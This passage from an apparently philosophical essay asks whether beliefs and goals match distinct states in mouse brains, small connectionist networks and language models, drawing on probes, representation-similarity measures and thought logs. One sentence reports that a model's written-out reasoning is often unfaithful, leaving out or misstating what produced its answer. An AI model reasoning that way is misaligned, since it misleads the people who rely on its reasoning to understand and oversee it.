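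This is hard to explain as a code for pictures, because the responses matched even though the cues differed. It can't be preparation for a particular choice either. But equally good prospects might attract equal attention, which could also explain the matching responses, and the result is only a correlation. The responses did play the same role in two animals, each with its own preferences, which is some evidence for a match at the level of function.

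The causal evidence is mixed. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex can bias choices, but that destroying or silencing it has had conflicting effects. For instance, *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) found no effect from inactivating the medial part. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, say that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between options whose value they have experienced directly. They favour the view that it represents how a task is structured, so that the animal can predict outcomes, including their value.

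Perhaps animals rely on learned preferences in familiar situations and work out values in new ones. That would reconcile many of these findings, but the prediction rule would then describe the mechanism only some of the time. Stimulation alone can't settle the question, because a current excites all the cells around the electrode, including those whose firing falls as value rises and those whose firing is unrelated to value. It therefore gives clearer evidence that the area influences choice than that value does.

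### What mice expect

The largest study of the belief side comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration that trained mice in 12 laboratories on the same task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 139 mice and 279 brain areas. The recordings yielded 621,733 units. Of these, 75,708 were well-isolated single neurons, and some of the others were clusters of several neurons.

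Mice turned a wheel to bring a striped pattern from the left or right of a screen to the centre. They got water if they did this correctly, and a burst of noise and a delay if they got it wrong. The pattern appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time for 20 to 100 trials, after which the favoured side could switch without warning. On some trials the pattern had no contrast, so the mice could only go by what they expected. They got 58.7 per cent of these trials right. An observer who calculated the odds perfectly from past trials, and chose each side as often as those odds suggested, would have got 61.1 per cent.

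Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, asked where the brain holds this expectation. They calculated the expectation an ideal observer would have on each trial and tried to recover it from neural activity in the half-second or so before the pattern appeared. Expectations and neural recordings both drift slowly, so they can match by chance. The researchers therefore generated 1,000 artificial sequences for each session and counted a result only if the real sequence did better than 95 per cent of them.

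The researchers could recover the expectation from 73 of 242 regions (30.2 per cent), when chance would give about 12. After they added imaging of activity across the brain's surface and corrected more strictly for the number of tests, 58 regions (24 per cent) remained. The regions ranged from the first relay for vision in the thalamus to areas that control movement. In one session, 160 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in the expectation, after subtracting what chance would produce.

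The neurons seem to register more than the mouse's posture, although a mouse may lean towards the side it expects. Posture is a serious concern because *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas* (Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues, 2025) found movement signals that varied across areas and were stronger near the motor periphery. Findling and colleagues could also predict the expectation from video of the mouse's body in 65 of 171 sessions. But when they subtracted whatever the video could predict, neural activity still carried information about the rest of the expectation.

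These results are correlations too. On trials with nothing to see, mice turned more often to the side that the recovered expectation favoured, which suggests that they used it, but nobody changed the expectation to see whether the choice would follow. Meshulam and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, silencing a region that seemed to be involved in a decision sometimes had little effect on behaviour. The match across individuals is also limited. The regions recur from mouse to mouse, but the researchers fitted a new formula to the neurons in each session and didn't show that one mouse's pattern for "probably left" resembles another's.

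### Expectation or readiness to turn?

The mice also updated their expectation in a way that is strange for a belief. Findling and colleagues found that the ideal calculation explained the mice's choices less well than a weighted average of their own recent turns, with each turn counting a little over four-fifths as much as the one after it. Using this average loses little accuracy, because a trained mouse is usually right. But when a mouse turns left and gets the burst of noise, it has conclusive evidence that the pattern was on the right, and yet both its expectation and the neural signal shift towards the left.

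The bias almost disappeared when the pattern was easy to see. This counts against explaining it as only a habit of repeating turns, because a plain tendency to turn left should have affected every trial. Findling and colleagues acknowledge that one could call the signal "motor preparation" in motor areas or "attention" in visual ones, but they think the label matters less than the fact that the signal predicts choices and depends on the last five or six turns.

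For a reduction of belief, it matters whether the right label is "expectation about the pattern" or "readiness to turn". A belief that the pattern will be on the left should combine with different desires to produce different actions, but these mice only worked for water, and under one rule. To apply the Evans and Davies test to a real case, researchers could reverse the rule, so that the mouse has to turn the wheel the other way to earn its water. An expectation about the pattern should survive the change and favour the opposite turn, whereas a readiness to turn left should not.

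In other tasks, the signals are less spread out across the brain. Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, trained male mice to classify tones while one answer earned more than the other. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex combined the expected reward with the choice, but the auditory cortex carried information about the sounds regardless of expected reward. This need not contradict the larger study, which tested expectations about where something would appear rather than about reward. But the difference shows that "prior expectation" can easily cover both a belief-like state and one that already includes what the animal wants.

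### Starting from the brain instead

All these researchers chose a psychological quantity first and then looked for it. Elizabeth Beam and colleagues tried to avoid this in *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology* (2021). They used an algorithm to group the brain structures and mental functions that went together in the texts and reported brain activity of nearly 20,000 human imaging articles, without starting from experts' categories. They then checked the groups against articles they had set aside, where the links between structure and function held up better than those in the leading expert frameworks. Psychiatric researchers have similar ambitions, as in Lett, Vaidya and colleagues' *Framework for Brain-Derived Dimensions of Psychopathology* (2025).

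Beam's links are correlations that recur across many groups of participants, as a match of kinds would require. But they connect broad domains with large structures, which is too coarse a scale to distinguish a belief about buses from a belief about trams. The algorithm also depends on psychology's existing vocabulary. It can regroup the words that scientists use for mental functions, but it can't find a function they have no word for.

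Some scientists think psychologists should revise their categories when these don't fit the brain. Russell Poldrack, one of Beam's co-authors, had warned for years that most brain regions are active in many tasks, so activity in a region is weak evidence for any one mental process. One response is to look for better categories, and another is to stop assuming that a good category needs its own region. The mouse results favour the second response, because expectation is spread over at least a fifth of the brain's regions and still helps to predict what a mouse will do when it can see nothing.

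Experiments have changed categories more convincingly by separating things that usually occur together. Kent Berridge found that rats without dopamine stop seeking food but still show the facial reactions of pleasure when someone puts sugar in their mouths. He concluded that *wanting* and *liking*, which people tend to assume go together, depend on different systems. This corrects folk psychology but doesn't threaten the prediction rule, which uses only wanting.

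## Do trained networks store beliefs as distinct and repeatable states?

Neuroscientists looking for expectations in a mouse can record only some of its neurons. Researchers studying an artificial neural network can read and change every weight and activation, and can train a second network for comparison. If beliefs are separate inner states that recur from one believer to another, they should be much easier to find in a trained network than in a brain.

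### A network that judges sixteen propositions

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a small network to say whether simple propositions about animals were true. Like the networks Churchland described, it had three layers, with 16 input units, four *hidden units* in the middle and one output unit. Each unit has an *activation*, a number that changes with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training is over. A hidden unit multiplies the activation of each input unit by the weight of its connection. It then adds up the results, together with a constant of its own called a bias, and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1. In the usual version,

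*h* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*x*₁₆ + *b*

The output unit does the same with the four hidden activations. The network has 64 weights into the hidden units, four into the output unit, and five biases, so everything it learned is in these 73 numbers.

The input is a row of sixteen 0s and 1s. The first eight stand for an animal and the last eight for a feature:

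| Animal | Code | Feature | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 11000011 | scales | 00110000 |
| cats | 11001100 | fins | 00001100 |
| fish | 11110000 | legs | 00111100 |

Ten of the sixteen propositions were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". Ramsey and colleagues trained the network by *backpropagation*, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and then adjusts that weight. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two propositions that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

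The network needs hidden units because of how the features are coded. The code for legs is the codes for scales and fins laid on top of each other. Suppose each input unit were connected straight to the output and raised or lowered the total by a fixed amount. Adding the units for fins to those for scales would then have to raise the total for dogs, which have legs but not scales, and lower it for fish, which have scales but not legs, and no fixed amounts can do both. Hidden units solve the problem because they can respond to combinations of an animal and a feature.

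The codes also show how training spreads information across the weights. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight input units, so an error about it can change 32 of the 64 weights into the hidden layer. Of these, 24 also carry signals when the input is "Dogs have paws". Every proposition uses the same four weights into the output unit. Correcting one answer therefore tends to disturb others, and training has to continue until a single set of weights works for all sixteen propositions.

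### No separate part for each belief

Ramsey and colleagues argue that folk psychology takes beliefs to be "functionally discrete", meaning that people can gain or lose them one at a time, and that a belief can be active on one occasion and idle on another. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice may have two reasons to go to her office, to send e-mail and to see her research assistant, but go today for only one of them. Older computer models of memory fit this picture. They store each proposition at its own node, so a programmer can delete "Cats have paws" without changing the rest.

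The trained network has no such nodes. Many weights contribute to each answer, and each of those weights also helps to store other answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition helped to cause an answer. If human memory works the same way, they argue, nothing in us is a particular belief, and beliefs don't exist, just as caloric and phlogiston don't. They defended only this conditional, not the claim that human memory does work that way. Their conclusion is about tokens, like Stich's earlier complaint that some models contain no isolated part for a single belief.

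Beliefs are hard to separate in the network because it stores many propositions in the same weights, which researchers call superposition. Spreading a belief over many places would not cause this difficulty by itself. A word processor may store the parts of a sentence at scattered addresses in a computer's memory, and someone who knows the addresses can still erase only that sentence. Daniel Haybron distinguishes superposition from scattered storage in an abstract listed on PhilArchive, and he defends explanations that cite particular pieces of stored information. Ramsey and colleagues admit that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone discovered a hidden scheme that kept the propositions functionally separate, but they think their critics must show that such a scheme is likely.

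Several critics suggested that a belief might be a pattern of activation, such as the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12) that the network's four hidden units take on when it receives "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, along with thousands of other things, but a network has only one pattern of activation at a time. Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested something closer to a disposition to produce the pattern. A disposition can last for years, but the same weights produce all of the network's dispositions, so Ramsey and colleagues see no way for one to be active while another is inactive.

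The comparison with Alice is weaker than it seems, because she has to decide what to do, whereas the network answers one question at a time and has no goals. If someone asks her whether dogs have fur, folk psychology doesn't require there to be a fact about whether her belief about their paws helped her answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* reports a related objection, that networks in which signals flow only forwards are too weak to explain even short-term memory. Results from such networks therefore can't show that every network capable of human thought lacks beliefs.

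Only the answer about cats' legs resembles an inference. Researchers could remove "Dogs have legs" from the training set, retrain the network, and check whether it still gives the same answer. This would show whether training on that proposition contributed to the answer, but not whether any state of the trained network corresponds to the proposition.

### Which belief was the cause?

The philosopher Andy Clark thought we could identify a belief as a cause without finding a separate part for it. As Stich describes the proposal in *Do True Believers Exist?*, a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 wouldn't have dialled if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, but she would have dialled even if she hadn't believed that cats have fur.

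Stich objects that people often have a second reason that could have led them to the same conclusion. Suppose Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He thinks of the train and infers that the butler is lying. If he hadn't known about the train, he might have remembered the hotel and drawn the same conclusion. Clark's test therefore wrongly rules out the belief about the train as a cause of his conclusion.

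Spare causes are a problem for this account of causation everywhere, so they don't show that networks in particular lack beliefs. But the problem is harder to solve for a trained network than for a computer that stores each belief separately, where we can check which entry the computer read. In the network, we first have to decide what "without the belief" means, because many different sets of weights would remove one answer, and they would change other answers by different amounts.

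*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* finds a gap earlier in the argument. Ramsey and colleagues infer from the absence of a distinct part of the network representing a proposition that the representation has no causal role. This would follow only if a state had to be a distinct part to be a cause. The paper compares this to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics whether or not biochemists recognise anything distinct that corresponds to it. The example is a poor one, because biochemists traced the disease to a single changed amino acid in haemoglobin in the 1950s. But the general point that a cause need not be a distinct part still holds, and it fits the earlier example of a traveller whose goal was a pattern across two units.

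The traveller's pattern counted as a goal because the rest of the system responded to it as a unit. But nobody has shown anything similar for the belief that dogs have fur, which the network stores in its 73 numbers.

Clark later replied, in his book *Associative Engines*, that folk psychology makes few claims about inner causes. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, describes this view as close to Dennett's, with two added conditions. To have a concept, a creature must be able to judge that it has misapplied the concept in the past, and it must sometimes have conscious experiences involving the concept. Clark added these conditions to rule out cases such as a robot controlled by an enormous lookup table. Stich doubts that his cat can judge that it has misapplied a concept, but says that many members of his family would insist that the cat has beliefs.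 He also accuses both sides, himself included, of deciding what ordinary people think a belief is without doing the research needed to find out.

### Adding one belief

According to *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel described a simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. If their description is right, beliefs could have separate effects even if they aren't stored in separate places. Eliminativists replied that none of the model's features both was distributed and had separate effects.

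Ramsey and colleagues' example illustrates this dispute in a small way. They trained a second network in the same way as the first, but added a seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs". The code for eggs, 11001000, begins with two 1s, while the code for every other feature begins with two 0s. So two of the sixteen input units are on only for this proposition.

We could therefore have added the new proposition to the first network without retraining it. Only eight weights lead from those two input units to the hidden units. Adjusting these weights could make "Fish have eggs" produce the same hidden pattern as "Fish have fins", which the network already accepts. The answers to the original sixteen propositions would not change, because the two units are off for all of them. Setting the eight weights back to their old values would remove the new answer.

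This shows that the network's design doesn't prevent it from gaining or losing one answer at a time. But the rejoinder to Forster and Saidel applies here too, because the new answer is separate only to the extent that it has weights of its own. The eight weights would also affect whether the network says that dogs have eggs, so they store something about eggs rather than one belief about fish. (Researchers have since tried to change single facts in language models, where inputs overlap much more.)

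Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, offers another way to resist elimination. He held that the numbers in these networks correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. This would explain why a single hidden unit doesn't stand for anything we have a word for. Ramsey and colleagues report that he compared older models of the mind to classical mechanics, and networks to quantum mechanics. They concede that the step from classical to quantum mechanics may have preserved the objects of the old theory, but they think the replacement of caloric is a better comparison. These are different positions on Churchland's scale from smooth to bumpy reductions, and we can't determine where human memory belongs on that scale from a network that has learned sixteen facts about animals.

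Smolensky also answered the argument, and Stich and Warfield replied to him and Clark together in *Do Connectionist Minds Have Beliefs?* By then Stich had come to doubt that so much depended on what folk psychology says about beliefs, and he cites the joint reply in support of that doubt. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, he explains that "folk psychology says many false things about beliefs" doesn't imply "there are no beliefs". The inference also needs a theory of what words refer to. If a word refers only to things that fit nearly everything a theory says about them, then small mistakes in the theory could imply that almost anything doesn't exist. If a word can refer to things that fit very little of the theory, it is hard to see why phlogiston isn't just oxygen under another name. Stich suspected that in such cases there is often no fact about which conclusion is right. So someone could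 accept everything that Ramsey and colleagues found in their networks without concluding that beliefs don't exist.

### Two networks with the same belief

The second network also supports a conclusion about types. Both networks answer "true" to "Dogs have fur", but Ramsey and colleagues report many widespread differences between their weights. A network trained on a few more or fewer propositions would be different again. They conclude that, in the language of connectionist theory, the networks that store this information share no feature that could appear in a law, and form only "a chaotically disjunctive set". Jerry Fodor had suggested that they put it this way. He had made the same argument about money, but he used it to defend psychology as a separate science, while they used it to argue that beliefs don't exist.

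However, networks can have different weights and still give the same answers. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections moves many weights but changes no answers, and four hidden units can be ordered in 24 ways. We can also reverse any hidden unit, so that it is high whenever it used to be low, and cancel the effect by changing its connection to the output and the output's bias. The same network can therefore have 24 × 2⁴, or 384, sets of weights. Some of the differences between the two networks could be of this kind, so comparing their weights may not reveal their similarities.

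Clark, in *Beyond Eliminativism*, argues that a good higher-level description can group mechanisms that differ physically, even if the terms of folk psychology don't pick out separate states. This is a fair defence of the word "belief", but it leaves open what, if anything, the grouped networks have in common internally. The eliminativist reply to Forster and Saidel accepted their points about types more readily than those about tokens, and offered a revised version of the original claim.

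### Meaning as position

A layer of four units has four activations at any moment, so each pattern of activation is a point in a four-dimensional space. Churchland proposed that a pattern's content depends on its position relative to the other patterns. On this view, two networks have the same concept of a dog if, in both networks, the point for dogs stands in the same relations to the points for cats, fish and so on.

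Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised two objections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The first was that brains differ in how many neurons they have and how those neurons are connected, and it isn't obvious how to compare positions in a four-dimensional space with positions in a fifty-dimensional one. The second was that similarity isn't enough for a theory of meaning, which also has to explain what words refer to and when sentences are true.

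Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered the first objection in 2000 by comparing the distances between points instead of the points themselves. For every pair of inputs, they measured the distance between the two corresponding points in each network, then calculated how well the two lists of distances correlated. The networks can have different numbers of units, because a distance is a single number in a space with any number of dimensions.

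Here is an invented example with three inputs.

| Pair | Distance in network 1 (2 hidden units) | Distance in network 2 (50 hidden units) |
|---|---|---|
| dogs and cats | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| dogs and fish | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| cats and fish | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.96, where 1 would mean that one column is a stretched or shifted copy of the other. Reordering or reversing the hidden units changes the list of weights but not what the network computes, and it doesn't affect this correlation.

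Laakso and Cottrell then trained real networks to classify inputs. They varied how the same inputs were encoded and how many hidden units the networks had. By their measure, networks trained on the same task developed strongly similar patterns. So two networks can have quite different connections and still arrange their inputs in much the same way. Ramsey and colleagues could not have found this by comparing weights. Townsend (2023) extended the method and used it to evaluate Churchland's account of representation against several others.

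The second objection still stands, and Francisco Calvo Garzón added another. Two people know very different things about their grandmothers. If everything someone knows about her grandmother affects the position of the pattern, the two people's patterns will differ greatly, even though both have the concept of a grandmother. Laakso and Cottrell's networks avoided this problem because they had all learned the same task. Nicholas Shea suggested looking at *clusters* of patterns rather than exact positions, which should leave more room for differences in what people know. Clusters can also be compared across networks of different designs, and they help cause what a network does.

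### Do large models converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. This would happen even among networks that have different designs and learn from different data, including when one learns from pictures and another from text.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the evidence for convergence was inflated in two ways, so larger models could seem to converge just because they are larger. First, wide layers look similar by chance. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score that runs from 0 to 1, compares the similarities among all the inputs in one network with those in another. If the activations in two layers of 1,000 units are pure noise, and researchers compare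 them on 1,000 inputs, the expected CKA is about 0.5 rather than 0. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match well. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs, so that one network's response to a dog might be paired with the other's response to a bus. They repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers, and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the networks still matched in which items were neighbours. If a picture of a dog is among the nearest neighbours of a picture of a wolf in one network, the captions for those pictures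 tend to be neighbours in the other. The distances between items did not match, even among close neighbours.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, suspected that this comparison mixed up two questions: whether researchers look at small or large regions of the space, and whether they compare which items are related or how far apart they are. To test large-scale structure without comparing distances, they joined all the items in each network into one tree, using links with the smallest possible total length. They then scored each pair of networks by the share of links that both trees contained. After the same sort of correction, the agreement was robust and generally grew with the models' capability, so the similarity between networks extends beyond which items are closest together.

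Agreement about distances was much weaker. You and colleagues gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log *d*₁ − log *d*₂| / τ)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the link's lengths in the two networks, each measured against the typical scale of its own network. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the two lengths differ by 1 per cent, the link counts for 0.99 when τ is 1, for about 0.37 when τ is 0.01, and for practically nothing when τ is 0.0001. No one should expect separately trained networks to pass the strictest version. The more important result is that as the test became stricter, more capable models gradually lost their advantage over weaker ones.

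The invented table above shows the same pattern. Both networks have the same closest pair and the same furthest pair, but the distances differ. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this in one simple kind of model. Two learners with different training objectives learn the same relation between items, but each converts it into distances by its own increasing function, so the order of the distances is the same even though the geometry differs. Several of the predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet the assumptions of this theorem and another one.

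Other results are less favourable to convergence. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that training made them less alike. Untrained models, whose weights were still random, had a CKA of 0.864, while trained models had a CKA of 0.612. Random networks of similar design presumably resemble one another because they preserve much of the structure of their inputs. The similarity among trained models was concentrated in the layers that process the input, and it was greatest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

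*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that words for related topics formed robust clusters in three of four models, but synonyms with dissimilar spellings did so in only one. If the models had converged on meaning, synonyms should have clustered at least as well as topically related words. The paper suggests that, for most of these models, the similarity is closer to shared statistics about which words occur together, and that it depends on a model's architecture.

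The score also depends on what researchers show the networks, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out. Two models might arrange animals similarly but political opinions differently. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes many competing measures and no settled account of what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

### A shared type or an analogue?

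These comparisons do avoid trivial matches, because researchers can't pair points however they like. They pair one network's response to an input with the other network's response to the same input, or to a caption of it. The shared inputs constrain the matching, as pressure and volume did for the two theories of gases. A correlation higher than shuffled pairings produce is therefore evidence that the networks share real structure.

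But if states *a* and *b* are of the same type, and so are *b* and *c*, then *a* and *c* must be too, and similarity doesn't guarantee this. If one network's distances correlate at 0.9 with a second's, and the second's at 0.9 with a third's, the correlation between the first and third can be as low as 0.62. To get types out of similarities, we would have to find natural gaps between clusters or choose a threshold, and the choice of threshold would partly decide how many types there are.

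Similar arrangements can also come from different mechanisms. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers who compare networks with brains have drawn wrong conclusions about mechanism from such similarities. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a network that recognises animals by shape and one that recognises them by background will both put the cows in one group and the camels in another. Their arrangements will match closely for these photographs, but if both are shown a cow on a beach, the first will group it with the cows and the second with the camels.

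Two networks can also share a content without sharing a belief. Ramsey and colleagues' first network has hidden patterns for both "Fish have legs" and "Fish have scales" but accepts only one of them. Imagine a third network that arranges all these patterns identically but has the opposite weights and bias at its output, so that it rejects everything the first accepts. Laakso and Cottrell's measure would give the two a perfect correlation. At most, this would show that both networks distinguish the same propositions in the same way. To find out which propositions each network accepts, we would have to look at how it uses the patterns.

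So similar geometry alone establishes only an analogue. It could be evidence for a shared type if the matching patterns also had matching effects. Researchers could test this by fitting a translation between two networks' activation spaces on one set of propositions. They could then translate the first network's pattern for a proposition outside that set, insert the result into the second network, and check whether that network answers and draws further conclusions as it does when given the proposition itself. The translation would have to be simple, since a sufficiently flexible one could itself perform the computation that the test is meant to find in the second network.

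## How can beliefs and goals be identified inside a language model?

Developers train language models mainly to predict the next *token* in a text, which is a word or part of a word. Each token enters the network as a long list of activations, and successive layers revise that list, drawing on the tokens that came before. Unlike the small network that judged propositions about animals, language models also give advice, write programs and carry out long tasks, so people readily describe them as believing and wanting things. Does anything inside a model fit those descriptions?

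### A log of thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers aim for a *thought log*, a running list of an AI system's propositional attitudes. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

Identifying a model's beliefs and goals requires knowing both which propositions it represents and its attitude to each. A list of active concepts doesn't show which proposition the system represents. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters because a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

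Chalmers also distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are active now, from *dispositional* ones, which are merely available. Someone who is asleep still has the dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France, while a judgement she makes when answering a quiz is occurrent. In a network, Chalmers places occurrent attitudes in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. This locates lasting beliefs, but it doesn't solve the problem that the same weights store many of them at once. Researchers also need different methods for the two kinds. They can read activations while the model runs, but to study what the weights store they usually have to ask the model many questions or change the weights.

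Most theories of what gives a state its content appeal to information, to use, or to both. A state carries *information* about cats if it correlates with the presence of cats. Its *use* is what it causes, such as talk about cats. Much of the disagreement over beliefs in language models comes from treating evidence that a state carries information as if it were evidence of how the state is used.

Chalmers grants the Churchlands that belief and desire may be crude categories, and is willing to count looser versions of them, such as a thermostat's "goal" of 70 degrees. This makes a thought log easier to build, but it also means that a successful log wouldn't necessarily vindicate folk psychology, because the states it listed might follow different rules.

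### Agents with written goals

Some theories of belief and desire don't require looking inside a model to identify these states. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with files of observations, goals and plans in ordinary English. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues in 2023. One agent's initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked them what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

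Dispositionalists hold that wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner seems to meet this condition. Interpretationists such as Davidson and Dennett would also credit it with a desire, since its day of conversations is hard to make sense of without assuming that it wants the party to happen. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that nearly every theory they consider allows language agents to have beliefs and desires. The main exceptions are theories that require conscious experience, though one of these, Eric Schwitzgebel's, would still count an agent with the right behaviour as a borderline believer.

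The written goal is also an unusually clear example of an inner state. It is a sentence that helps to cause behaviour, much as Fodor imagined, and anyone can delete it and see whether the invitations stop. But the language model still has to combine the goal with the agent's observations, and the file doesn't show how. The model may also have tendencies that nobody wrote down.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Chalmers warns that this reasoning is often unfaithful as a thought log, because it can leave out or misstate what produced the answer. To check it, researchers need another way to find out what the model is doing.

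### What a probe detects

The commonest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give a clear example. They fed a model statements they knew to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded the activations at the final full stop. In one of their models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that is a list of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. For each layer they fitted the formula

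*p* = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*))

where *h* is the list of activations, *μ* is its average over the training statements, and *p* is the probability that the statement is true. The probe works like one hidden unit of the animal network, with *w* as its weights and σ as the squashing function. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and statements that lie further along it get a higher probability. Researchers call it a *truth direction*.

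A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about truth, but not that the model uses it. Activations preserve a great deal about the input, so a probe might detect whether a sentence mentions a capital city even if nothing later in the network depended on that. A more flexible probe can extract more, but it is then harder to distinguish what the network computed from what the probe computed.

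Researchers can close some of this gap by intervening on a network's activations. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read off which squares held black and white pieces. When they altered the activations so that the probes read white where they had read black, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Chalmers considers this much stronger evidence of a real representation than the probe results alone.

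No one could finish training a separate probe for every proposition, so a method must pair propositions with internal states systematically, as a bridge law for belief must. Chalmers describes a small step in this direction by Feng and colleagues in 2024. One of their probes finds names in the activations, another finds countries, and a third finds which name goes with which country. Together, they can produce "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for that sentence.

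### Four criteria for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for when it is useful to call an internal state a belief. A state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is *accuracy*. On subjects where the model should know the answers, the state should mostly mark true statements as true, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. This is hard to test because researchers have to use settled facts, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners. An early probe by Azaria and Mitchell scored above 80 per cent on common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences containing "not", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent.

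*Coherence* requires the state to treat a statement and its negation as opposites and to treat rewordings of a statement alike. Researchers can test this without knowing whether the statement is true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer won't hold that it is both even and odd. Coherence alone doesn't show that a state is a belief, because a consistent work of fiction is also coherent.

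*Uniformity* means that one decoding method works across different subjects, such as cities, numbers and people. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this criterion partly on practical grounds, since a researcher who needed a new method for every subject could never find out what a model believes about a new one. They accept that a model could track truth differently for different subjects, so failing this criterion is evidence against a single representation of truth but not necessarily against beliefs.

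The last criterion, *use*, requires the state to affect the output as a belief would. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain, and we shift its state for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false". If the state is a belief, the advice should get worse, and the model might recommend a newspaper instead. Changing the model's answer from "true" to "false" when someone asks whether umbrellas keep people dry isn't enough, since a state that only selects the next word could do that.

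Use is the hardest criterion to test, because a belief has no fixed effect on its own. A liar and an honest speaker can use the same true belief to say different things. To predict what should happen when a belief changes, we have to know or assume what the system is trying to do. Davidson made the same point about people when he denied that we can attribute beliefs one at a time.

### Do truth probes work on new subjects?

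Experiments on uniformity have given mixed results. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on nine sets of statements in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The factual sets began with simple claims about cities and added negations, conjunctions and counting. The arithmetical sets contained one, two or three operations. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every false statement ranked above every true one.

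In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on simple claims about cities was nearly perfect on such claims from the fourth layer onward. But between the fourth and tenth layers it scored about 0 on negated claims, classifying "Paris is not in Australia" as false and "Paris is not in France" as true. A probe that only detected whether a city and a country belong together would give the same results. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe did well on both kinds of claim. The layer a researcher chooses can therefore affect whether she finds something like truth or something like matching names.

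At the twenty-fifth layer, a probe trained only on one-step sums scored 0.96 on average on facts about cities, including negated and combined ones. This is impressive evidence for uniformity, because sums and cities have so little in common. Probes did worse on harder tasks. One trained on counting over lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, although one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Some of these failures may occur because the model has no belief for a probe to find, as might happen if it can't check a three-step sum by the time it reaches the full stop. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes' results with the models' own answers.

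The truth direction also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct, the truth direction for simple facts was almost perpendicular to the one they found when they just presented the statement.

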